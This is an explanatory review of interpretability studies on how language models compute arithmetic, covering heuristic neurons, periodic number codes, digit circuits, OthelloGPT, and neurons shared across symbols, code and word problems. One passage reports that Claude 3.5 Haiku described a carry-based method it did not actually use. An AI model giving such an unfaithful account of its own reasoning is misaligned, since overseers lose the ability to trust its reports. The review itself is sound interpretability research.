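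They compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 it answered wrongly. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the wrongly answered prompts than to the correctly answered ones, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total push toward the right answer was slightly weaker on the wrongly answered prompts, as the second explanation predicts.

This is modest support, because the difference was small and almost any explanation in which these neurons raise the right answer's score would predict it. The model answers wrongly only when the right number doesn't have the highest score. A stronger test would explain the particular wrong answer the model gives, but the failure analysis measured only how much the neurons raised the right answer's score. For example, if the model answers 148 to a subtraction whose result is 158, the rules for the units digit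 evidently worked and those for the range or the tens digit did not.

### The same rules throughout training

A language model might start with one way of doing arithmetic and later switch to another, as small networks do in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a switch in Pythia-6.9B because its developers published copies of the model saved during training. They examined 13 of these checkpoints, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. Step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint at which they considered the model's arithmetic good enough to study.

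The rules of the finished model appeared gradually. The share of its labelled neurons that already had the same label rose steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint. Earlier checkpoints also had labelled neurons that later lost their role, but the neurons that kept their label to the end accounted for an average of 79% of all the labelled neurons' contribution at each checkpoint.

The researchers then checked whether the model had relied on a different mechanism earlier in training. At every checkpoint, they took 50 correctly answered prompts for each operation and removed 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the prompt. Removing 25 per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, while removing the same number of randomly chosen labelled neurons reduced it much less. No other mechanism seems to have produced the right answers at any checkpoint. The researchers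 suggest that models may settle on simple rules early and then reinforce them, and that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture.

The choice of model limits this conclusion. Pythia-6.9B never became good at arithmetic, so its training history can't show whether a model that does, such as Llama3-8B, goes through a switch on the way. Its best result, 75% on division, is less impressive than it looks because half the division problems have the answer 0. The analysis also can't show what happened before step 23,000.

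### Replications and competing evidence

The study by Naganna and colleagues is the closest to a replication. They ranked neurons by patching and classified them with the same method and threshold in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Because they were asking whether the same neurons also do arithmetic in code and word problems, they labelled only neurons that were important in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, this gave the following numbers:

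| Operation | Important neurons | Neurons with a label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 76% |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 95% |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 100% |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 55% |

In all, 81% of these neurons had a label, compared with 91% in the original study. For addition in the smallest model, the share was 61%. The lower figures don't contradict the original ones, because the neurons were selected differently. The results show that the labelling also works in related models, but not that the categories are the right ones, since both studies used the same categories. Naganna and colleagues also used only prompts that the models answered correctly, which for Llama-3.2-1B were 21% of the multiplications written with symbols.

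*Arithmetic in the Wild* used a different method of selecting neurons and traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, far fewer than the 3,200 important neurons in the original study by Nikankin and colleagues. The original study included every neuron with a large effect on the final answer, which could include neurons that only convert a finished sum into a token. *Arithmetic in the Wild* instead looked for the neurons that write the sum into the model's state.

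Different methods can find different neurons even when they are looking for the same ones. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tried to recover the 28 neurons with a technique that needs less computation, which estimates each neuron's effect from one run forwards and one backwards through the network. The technique's 40 highest-ranked neurons for addition included 17 of the 28. For the related questions about weekdays, they included 14 of 15.

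Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, interprets Llama-3-8B-Instruct as adding numbers in stages. Yan trained probes on every layer. Probes for the carries into the different columns began to improve around layer 14, and probes for the sum improved sharply around layer 16. Both reached nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19. Individual digits of the sum became reliably readable only in later layers, and in the largest group of test problems, the right answer first had the highest score in layer 30.

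In Yan's interpretation, the model first recognizes the form of the problem, then computes carries and sums, then represents the digits of the result and finally prepares the output. That order is compatible with simple rules in many layers. In column addition, the carries have to come before the sum, but the probes for both became accurate at about the same depth. Yan didn't alter any of these quantities, so the study can't show that the model uses carries to produce its answer. The model might compute the sum in another way that also lets probes read the carries.

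Barman and colleagues report a result that fits the bag of heuristics better. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on arithmetic and trained a linear probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe could recover the last digit of each number being added, but almost nothing about the last digit of the sum. A model that added the units column as a separate step should represent that digit somewhere, though possibly in a form or place that this probe would miss.

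Nikankin and colleagues warned that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently, since column methods require separate digits. Baeumel and colleagues tested one such model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, on three-digit sums without carries. When the model was about to write the hundreds digit of the answer, most of its later MLP neurons were sensitive to the hundreds column. A second group, large in only a few layers, was sensitive to the tens column. No neurons passed the threshold for sensitivity to the units column.

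Baeumel and colleagues conclude that Gemma works out the digit it is about to write and perhaps checks the next column for a carry. Llama3-8B must work out all three digits in one forward pass. The two kinds of model therefore solve different problems in each pass, so the warning was justified. Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons that follow simple rules only in Llama3-8B, where they found neurons much like those that Nikankin and colleagues describe. They suggest that these neurons may be fragments of circuits for single digits. Whether Gemma's neurons also follow simple rules is untested.

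### A board game with the same pattern

Researchers found something similar in 2024 in OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights that predicts which moves are legal next in the board game Othello. In Othello, a player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. OthelloGPT's training data consisted of random legal games, written as lists of moves. To predict legal moves well, it has to keep track of the board, and earlier work had found that probes can read the state of each square from its activity. When researchers changed that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match.

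*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report, describes how the network seems to work out the board and the legal moves. One of the network's rules is roughly that if a disc has just landed on A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors.

Other neurons recognize arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three middle layers recognized about 75% of the game's 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. Removing one of these neurons from the middle of the network lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 points on average, so the prediction again depends on many rules. Removing such neurons from the last layer raised the probability by 15 points, which suggests that they lower the probability of moves that earlier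 layers have made too likely.

OthelloGPT's top prediction is an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. A large collection of local rules can therefore be nearly exact when the number of possible situations is limited, as it also is for numbers that fit in one token. Arithmetic on numbers of any length has no such limit, so Nikankin and colleagues find a reliance on simple rules more surprising there than in a board game.

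The researchers who studied OthelloGPT could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm. One reader of the report commented that a fast electronic adder also consists of many simple operations running in parallel, so someone who examined its parts one at a time might not recognize the algorithm.

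## Periodic codes, digit-by-digit circuits and parallel estimates in language models

Many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in single neurons are periodic. A neuron that raises the score of every even number, for example, repeats its pattern every two numbers, and one that raises the score of every number ending in 8 repeats every ten. Other researchers think such neurons belong to an orderly code, in which a language model represents a number by its position in several cycles of different lengths. Nearly all their evidence comes from open models with up to eight billion weights, adding numbers small enough to be single tokens.

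### Fast and slow waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, to add two numbers up to 260. The questions were in ordinary language, such as "Put together 15 and 93." The model got 99.74% of new sums right.

To see how the answer formed, the researchers converted the model's state after each layer into logits, as if that layer were the last. Between layers 20 and 30, the number with the highest logit was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. They also converted each module's contribution to the state into logits. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, and the MLP in layer 45 raised the logits of numbers with the same last digit as the answer.

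Fourier analysis describes any such list of scores as a sum of waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers gives 8, 18 and 108 the same score, so it can only indicate the last digit. A wave that rises and falls once between 0 and 520 can only indicate the answer's rough size. In the model's last 15 layers, the short-period waves that stood out had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves in the final scores were enough to pick out 108.

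Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs these waves by removing either the fast ones, with periods of up to about ten, or the slow ones. Accuracy was then:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors are more informative than the drops in accuracy. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without fast waves in attention, the answers were off by less than 6, so they were still roughly the right size. General damage to the network would probably not affect the size and the last digit separately.

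The researchers conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size and attention mainly finds the remainder. The claim about attention is less secure. Removing the fast waves from attention alone leaves accuracy at 78%, but removing them from the MLPs too lowers it to 27%, so the MLPs must also supply information about the remainder.

The waves come from training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on sums alone, it had no strong fast waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which were pretrained but not fine-tuned on sums, showed similar waves when given four solved examples in each prompt. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's. All of GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, but the researchers could see only its answers. A missed carry into the tens place would also make an answer off by exactly 10,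 so this pattern alone is weak evidence of waves.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a formula for how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent a number a at its own token:

state(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The bracket has nine entries, one for a itself and two for each period T. C is a matrix that the researchers fitted to the model's states. As the number increases, one part of the state grows steadily while the others move in circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

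The researchers tested the formula by patching. In GPT-J, on sums of two numbers below 100, they replaced the state at the first number with the state for a different number and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer, the real state raised it by 8.34 and the state calculated from the formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A general-purpose summary that, like the formula, used nine quantities raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. When the researchers fitted the formula to the numbers in shuffled order, patching had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

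The formula worked less well for some other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the formula raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the general-purpose summary and 7.86 for the real state. The model's representation of numbers therefore contains something the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotating these helices, like the "clock" algorithm in small networks trained on modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that into logits. Twenty of the 448 heads accounted for 84% of the heads' total effect. With only about 1% of the neurons kept, the model could still answer 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced those neurons' inputs with values from a formula made of periodic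 functions of a, b and a + b, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric formulas for adding angles, but in small networks the "pizza" procedure reaches the same angle without those formulas. The helix for the sum fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and they suggest that Llama may use additional methods because its MLPs are built differently.

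Adding positions along a number line is too imprecise to explain how accurately GPT-J adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's internal states for numbers, and the fit was almost perfect (0.997, where 1 is exact). But adding positions on that line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a small error is enough to mistake one for another.

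### Inside Llama's addition neurons

Each neuron in Llama's MLPs calculates two quantities and multiplies them. The trigonometric formulas need such a product, with one factor for each number. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that in questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons in layer 18 that write the sum used one factor for the starting point and the other for the number to add. In plain sums such as 6 + 8, however, both factors in all 28 neurons depended on both numbers, so the study doesn't establish that plain addition uses the formulas.

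The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group finds the remainder of the sum for its own period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company's own account of this research, gives 6 + 8 as an example:

6 + 8 → 0 + 0 = 0 on the circle of 2

6 + 8 → 1 + 3 = 4 on the circle of 5

6 + 8 → 6 + 8 = 14, which is 4 on the circle of 10

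The vectors that a group adds together point to the right place on that group's circle, so no single neuron has to hold the remainder. This partly explains how neurons come to respond to the last digit of a result, which the labels for rules don't explain.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that layer instead lowered it only to 86%. Most of this smaller loss came from sums in which both numbers were large, so the researchers think they missed some neurons with longer periods. They changed the model's answers by setting its circles to the values for a different sum, but they had to make the circles about ten times larger than normal. So the circles affect the answer, but other parts of the model probably carry information about it too.

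### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers at once, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, a typical wrong answer would be 823 or 633. If the model stored a number as a quantity, its mistakes should mostly be near misses, such as 831. When the model compared numbers that differ in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if the units differed and 8% if the hundreds did, although a difference in the hundreds makes the numbers much further apart.

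Levy and Geva trained probes to read each digit of a number as one of ten positions on a circle. The probes recovered every digit in 91% of unseen numbers for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time.

They then altered individual digits in Llama's layer 3 while the model was completing "375 + 0 =". Turning a digit's circle halfway round adds 5 to that digit without carrying, so altering the tens of 375 should give 325. The answer was exactly as intended in 15% of cases for the hundreds and units and 10% for the tens, and it was at least close in about half of the cases. The rates of exact answers are far above the 0.1% expected by chance, but they leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained, perhaps because the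 model has other copies of the number or had already used some of the information before layer 3.

A code with a circle for each digit is hard to distinguish from a code made of waves. Adjacent digits are 36° apart on a circle for the tens digit, while adjacent whole numbers are 3.6° apart on a circle with period 100, where the numbers from 70 to 79 span an arc of 32.4°. A probe that divided the period-100 circle into ten equal arcs would read the tens digit perfectly, even if the model had no separate code for it. A half turn also changes 75 to 25 on both circles. The results from the probes and the digit experiment are therefore compatible with waves of period 10, 100 and 1,000.

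Baeumel and colleagues looked for separate circuits for the digits, not only separate codes. In Llama 3 8B, they scored each MLP neuron by how well its activity distinguishes the pairs of digits in one column. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the pair from the high-scoring neurons alone. The classifier worked best for the units and hundreds. They report that intervening on the neurons for one column can selectively change that digit of the answer.

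On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers belonged to at least one of these circuits. That is about 300 times the share that the 28 addition neurons make up in layer 18 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. However, the methods identify different things. A neuron can respond to the digits in a column without contributing much to the sum, and the size of a digit circuit depends on the threshold the researchers chose.

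### Where and when the model adds

A model that reads 42 + 20 − 15 could add the first two numbers as soon as it reaches the 20, then carry 62 forward. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama-3-8B needs to do this. The researchers replaced each token's state after the first 15 layers with its average over many problems that had the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere. The state at the 20 therefore still contained the 20 and the general form of the problem, but no information about the 42.

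They then let the last token read from the other tokens in only two layers, 15 and 16. After that, it could use only what it had already collected and a marker at the start of the text, which these models need to work normally. Of the problems that the full model got right, the restricted model still got 99.5% right when adding three numbers and 94.4% when adding two and subtracting a third. So Llama can collect all three numbers at the last token and do the arithmetic there, in the second half of its layers, without first working out 62 at the position of the 20.

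The restricted model did not always do as well on simpler problems. It kept 85% of additions of two numbers and 71% of multiplications. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 77% and 50%. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B needed seven or eight layers to transfer the numbers and still kept only about 60–65% of additions. Either some of the arithmetic in these cases depends on earlier exchanges between tokens, or the replacement damages the states in some other way.

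The timing agrees with the studies of periodic codes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers reach the last token just before the layer that contains the 28 addition neurons. In GPT-J, Mamidanna and colleagues allowed this transfer in layers 9 to 16, which include the layers where Kantamneni and Tegmark found most of the heads that copy the helices. The evidence for where these models calculate is therefore stronger than the evidence for how they do it.

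It may also explain why Zhou and colleagues credited attention with finding remainders, while the later studies credited MLPs. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found five heads that receive the helix for the sum from earlier MLPs and output it directly to the logits. An attention module can therefore contribute the right remainder to the answer without calculating it, though nobody has shown that this happens in GPT-2-XL.

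### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic released in 2024, works out 36 + 59. Anthropic's researchers replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute network whose units are easier to interpret, and measured how strongly these units affected one another on this problem.

The trace contains two main parallel paths. One uses the last digits, with a unit that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 supporting answers ending in 5. The other uses the approximate sizes of the numbers and supports answers near 92, and the two paths combined give 95.

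When the researchers prompted the model to explain how it got the answer, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace shows no such carry. The model was trained on many explanations of addition written by people, and it seems to have learned to produce such explanations separately from learning to add. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of the method it used, even when the answer is right.

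The trace relies on a substitute network that only approximates the real one, and tracing one sum in detail doesn't show how many other sums the model handles the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also much weaker than current frontier models, which may add differently.

### How a remainder and a range fix one answer

The range in this example, 88 to 97, contains ten consecutive numbers, and only 95 ends in 5. More generally, for any modulus m, a correct remainder modulo m and a correct range of m consecutive whole numbers leave exactly one answer. Two different numbers with the same remainder are at least m apart, so they can't both fit in a range whose ends are m − 1 apart.

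A model can therefore get an exact answer from an inexact estimate without computing a carry. The last digits 6 and 9 are enough to give the 5. The estimate supplies the 9 in the tens place, including the effect of the carry. If the estimate is always within 4 of the true sum, the last digit is enough to identify the exact sum.

This also explains a common kind of error. If the model has the right last digit but its estimate is too far off, the answer will be wrong by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. They rejected forgotten carries as the cause of the low answers, because these were no more likely than other errors to involve units digits that sum to 10 or more. They think the fault lies in the last step, where waves of period 10 also give high scores to the numbers 10 above and below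 the correct answer.

The argument works only over a limited range, whereas column addition has no such limit. Suppose a model's estimate is always within 1% of the true sum. Sums up to 400 are safe, because the estimate is off by at most 4. If the model also has the remainder modulo 100, it can tolerate an error of 49, so sums up to 4,900 are safe. For a sum of 500,000, the estimate narrows the answer only to roughly 495,000 to 505,000, and about 100 numbers in that range have the right last two digits.

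*Arithmetic in the Wild* describes a case where the range is missing. The researchers copied the model's internal sum from "six months after August", where August counts as 8, into an unrelated addition problem. This raised the model's score for 14, as expected, but it also raised the score for 114, and occasionally 114 scored higher. The circles with periods up to 100 can't distinguish the two. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds in questions about months because answering them never requires it.

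Once a model has a number's position on the circle of 100, shorter cycles add no new information, but they make the model more reliable. The number 17 is only 3.6° from 16 and 18 on the circle of 100, but directly opposite both on the circle of 2. Removing only the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

### Rules or an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues say that language models add without an algorithm, but Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they use one. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but they gave the models different addition problems. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, and GPT-J got 23% of additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added an instruction to the prompt, and GPT-J got 80.5% right. A model might add small numbers systematically and larger numbers less so. Kantamneni and Tegmark also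 found that GPT-J's main direction of variation jumps at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "algorithm". One account treats a neuron that responds to sums from 150 to 180 and one that responds to sums ending in 8 as two simple rules, and the other treats them as slow and fast components of a single code. A set of remainders and ranges that covers all sums below 200 is an algorithm if an algorithm only has to work over a stated domain, but not if it has to work for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues are right that nothing found so far in these models would extend to numbers of any length. But the word "bag" suggests rules that overlap by luck, whereas the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are organized into separate groups for separate periods.

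Both accounts are incomplete. The first does not explain why the rules would cover every sum in the range. In the second, the helix captures most of the information GPT-J uses about each number, but the rotation itself has not been observed, and the helix fits worst in the most accurate of the three models.

An experiment could distinguish some of these accounts by changing only the model's code for the last digit of the answer. Suppose a model is about to answer 32 + 59 = 91, and an experimenter changes that code from 1 to 9. If the model stores a separate tens digit, the answer should become 99. If it combines the last digit with an estimate of about 91, the answer should become 89, the nearest number that ends in 9. If it uses a loose collection of rules, there is no definite prediction, because the result would depend on which rules support each number.

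The published interventions don't settle this. Levy and Geva changed digits by 5, which is the least informative amount because if the last digit of 375 becomes 0, 370 and 380 are equally close to the original. *Arithmetic in the Wild* changed all the circles together to match a new sum, so the circles were never inconsistent with one another.

Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare models without first agreeing on a description of how they work. Their test alters components that don't affect a model's behaviour on a task, producing variants that should still use the same method. It then checks whether two models' internal states differ more from each other than one model's differ from those of its variants. On a sentence-completion task, GPT-2 models resembled one another and so did Pythia models, but the two families differed, as earlier circuit studies had reported. For addition, researchers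 could build one transformer that combines remainders with an estimate and another that follows many overlapping rules, then test which one GPT-J resembles more.

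## Whether symbols, word problems and code use the same arithmetic neurons

Llama3-8B can complete "226 − 68 =", answer a question about someone who has 226 stamps and gives away 68, and predict the result of a line of Python that does the same subtraction. It might use one set of neurons for all three, or it might have learned to subtract separately for each kind of text. If it uses one set, different kinds of text already share a calculator inside the model, though this would be reuse only in a weak sense because nobody has moved the calculator.

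### One calculation in three formats

Naganna and colleagues tested this most directly, using three Llama-3 models and the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Every answer was a single token. The models' accuracy varied a lot between formats, most clearly in multiplication:

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |
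| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |

The smallest model got more than three times as many multiplication problems right in code as in symbols. Either it multiplies differently in the two formats, or it has one mechanism that symbols often fail to activate properly.

To find out, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons separately for each format and operation, using only problems that the model got right. A fast approximation picked 2,000 candidates in each layer, and activation patching then ranked those one at a time. The ranking covered only the last token before the answer and, in Llama-3-8B, only layers 16 and above. The researchers then compared the three lists:

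overlap = neurons on all three lists / neurons on at least one list

The overlap was highest with lists of about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the lists grew longer. So the most important neurons tend to be common to all three formats, while less important ones are more specific to one. The overlap can't be due to chance, because each layer of Llama-3-8B has about 14,000 MLP neurons, and three random lists of 100 would almost never have a neuron in common.

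The shared neurons are still a minority. If the 784 shared neurons for addition in Llama-3-8B come from the top 200 in each of 16 layers, they make up about a quarter of each list.

Many of the shared neurons also seem to do the same job in each format. For addition, 54% got exactly the same set of rule labels in all three formats, compared with 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For the other operations, 20–25% did, compared with 1–2% with shuffled labels. Exact agreement is a strict standard because one neuron can have several labels.

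In one test, the researchers left the shared neurons intact and replaced the activity of all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards with its average. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's level with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. It recovered more gradually for multiplication and division. In a knockout test, they replaced the activity of only the shared neurons, and faithfulness fell quickly. Knocking out the same number of random neurons had little effect.

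Naganna and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons are necessary and sufficient for arithmetic within the later MLPs. The restriction to later MLPs is important because all the attention heads and all the layers before 16 stayed intact, so the rest of the model could still read the story or the code, work out that it called for a subtraction and deliver the numbers. The comparison with random neurons is also weak, since most of them do little on any given prompt. Knocking out the shared neurons during unrelated tasks, as Barez and colleagues recommend, would show whether they serve arithmetic in particular.

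### Copying activity from a successful run into a failed one

The researchers next looked for pairs of numbers that the model handled correctly in one format but not in another. Suppose it gets 32 + 59 right in a word problem but wrong in symbols. They ran the word problem, stored the shared neurons' activity at the last token, and copied it into the same neurons during the failed run with symbols. They changed nothing else in that run.

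Copying the stored activity into about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, whether the activity came from code or word problems. It corrected 80–85% of the failed multiplications. For division, activity from word problems corrected about 90%, while activity from code gave less consistent results that worsened as the number of neurons increased. Copying activity into random neurons corrected almost nothing.

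Naganna and colleagues take this as evidence that the model fails because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses different neurons in the failing format. But the successful and failed runs have the same numbers and therefore the same right answer. The copied activity may contain that answer, in which case copying it replaces the wrong answer without fixing the calculation.

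There are good reasons to suspect this. In Llama-3-8B, a probe can read the answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards in all three formats. Of the 16 layers that received copied activity, 13 are in that range. The neurons' labels also support this suspicion. For addition in symbols, about 79% of the labels describe the result, such as its last digit or approximate size, and about 21% describe the numbers to be added.

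The random-neuron control can't show whether the shared neurons repair the calculation or deliver its result, because random neurons carry little information about the answer and should fail in either case. A more useful control copies activity from a problem with different numbers. If activity from 21 + 17 makes the model answer 91 to 32 + 59, it has switched on a mechanism that uses the numbers in the second problem. If the model answers 38, the activity has delivered a finished answer. Naganna and colleagues describe a control with mismatched numbers, but they report results only for random neurons.

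Even with that control, the shared neurons might need to respond to the particular numbers in order to calculate. Activity from 21 + 17 would then not help with 32 + 59, even if copying activity from the matching problem had not supplied the answer. A better test would use activity from 40 + 51, which has the same result as 32 + 59 but different inputs. If it corrected as many failures as activity from the matching problem, the neurons would probably be carrying the result. Another test could copy activity only in layers 16 to 18, before a probe can reliably read the answer.

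The transfer shows that later parts of the model can use these neurons' output in the same way whether it came from a word problem, a program or symbols. The model therefore represents the result the same way for all three formats, though it may compute that result differently in each.

### Choosing the operation before calculating

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model chooses an operation separately from carrying it out. They took stories with letters instead of numbers, such as someone who has x apples and eats y of them, and copied the model's state at the last token, one layer at a time, into a story that calls for 5 + 3. The letter stories could not supply a numerical answer. In Llama-3 8B, copying from around layers 13 to 15 lowered the score of 8 and raised the score of 2 until 2 scored higher,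 which indicates that the model applied the subtraction from the first story to the numbers in the second.

The effect was almost the same when the two stories had unrelated wording. Multiplication and division could also replace addition in this way. The model therefore represents the operation in a form that doesn't depend much on the story, and later layers can combine it with new numbers.

When both stories contained numbers, the results depended on the layer. The researchers copied the state for 5 + 3 into a problem that calls for 11 − 7. At layers 13 and 14, this favoured 18, which is the donor's operation applied to the receiving problem's numbers. From layer 15, where the copied state starts to include the donor's numbers, 18 became less likely and 8 more likely. By layer 18, the copied state made the model answer 8.

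Cheng and colleagues call this sequence "abstract-then-compute". The model chooses the operation at layers 13–14, moves the numbers to the last token at layers 15–16 and calculates mainly in the MLPs from layer 18. This timing matches that found for plain sums. It also strengthens the objection to the transfer experiment by Naganna and colleagues, because it shows that patching at layer 18 can copy over a finished answer. The comparison isn't exact, since Cheng and colleagues copied the whole state at a layer, not just selected neurons.

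The same study tested which of these steps limits performance on real word problems, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that take two to eight steps. When the models had to answer without written working, they were better at writing the right expression than at evaluating it. Written working raised accuracy at evaluating expressions by an average of 58.7 percentage points across four models, but raised accuracy at writing expressions with letters by only 6.7 points. A model can therefore score low on word problems even if it is fairly good at working out what to calculate.

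A better calculator would help such models only when they had already formed the right expression. Without written working, Llama-3 8B gave the right expression with letters for only 45.7% of the problems, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B for 76.8%. The layer-by-layer evidence comes from problems with one or two operations, because the models often fail on longer ones in a single forward pass.

### Months, hours and the year of a journal

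Llama-3.1-8B can reuse its addition neurons when the answer isn't a number. When asked which month is six months after August, it first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that, of the 28 neurons that write ordinary sums, 16 also met the researchers' threshold for questions about months, 15 for weekdays and nearly all for hours. Only one neuron outside the 28 met the threshold for any of these questions.

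The researchers tested this reuse by copying the model's internal sum between tasks. When they copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. With copied sums, it gave the right month about as often as it normally does on such questions. For weekdays and hours, too, at least 40% of the copied sums produced the expected answer. Because the copied sum came from a problem with numbers and the model answered with the name of a month, the later layers must have converted the number into a month.

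Copying in the other direction showed that the model keeps the ordinary sum until it converts it to a month. Three months and fifteen months after December are both March, but copying from these two questions into an addition prompt gave different numbers. The model produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and it never produced a month.

This also showed where some mistakes arose. When the model wrongly answered questions such as "what is twenty months after October?", the researchers copied its internal sum into an addition prompt. In 63% of these cases the sum was right (30 in this example), and the error arose when the model converted it to a month.

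The evidence covers one model and only questions that require counting forwards. The researchers didn't test questions such as "what month is four months before July?", and they didn't work out how the model converts a sum to a month.

The researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 found that the unit for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in less obviously mathematical text, such as a table of astronomical observations. A measurement had started at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model had to predict that this one would end at minute 45.

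The unit was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted the year of publication, 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the unit with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The last digit changed to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9, as it should if the model used the unit to calculate the year.

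The model can also use a result without stating it. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the units for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. When other units indicate that a multiplication follows, the 9 also feeds into the calculation of 27. These few selected examples show that reuse occurs, but not how common it is.

### When the numbers become words

Symbols, code and the word problems in the study by Naganna and colleagues all used the same answer tokens. Spelling the numbers out is a harder test of reuse, because the model has to recognize that "forty-four" and 44 are the same number. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

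The researchers looked for the neurons that make a model favour its own answer to "44 + 22" over its own answer to "44 − 22". This works even when both answers are wrong, as they often were. For each format, they kept the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect and measured the overlap with the digit neurons, as the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit neurons |
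|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons on one list are also on the other. For Spanish and Italian, the share is about one in seven or eight. Two random lists would share about 1%, so the overlap is far above chance, but most of the neurons on each list are not on the other.

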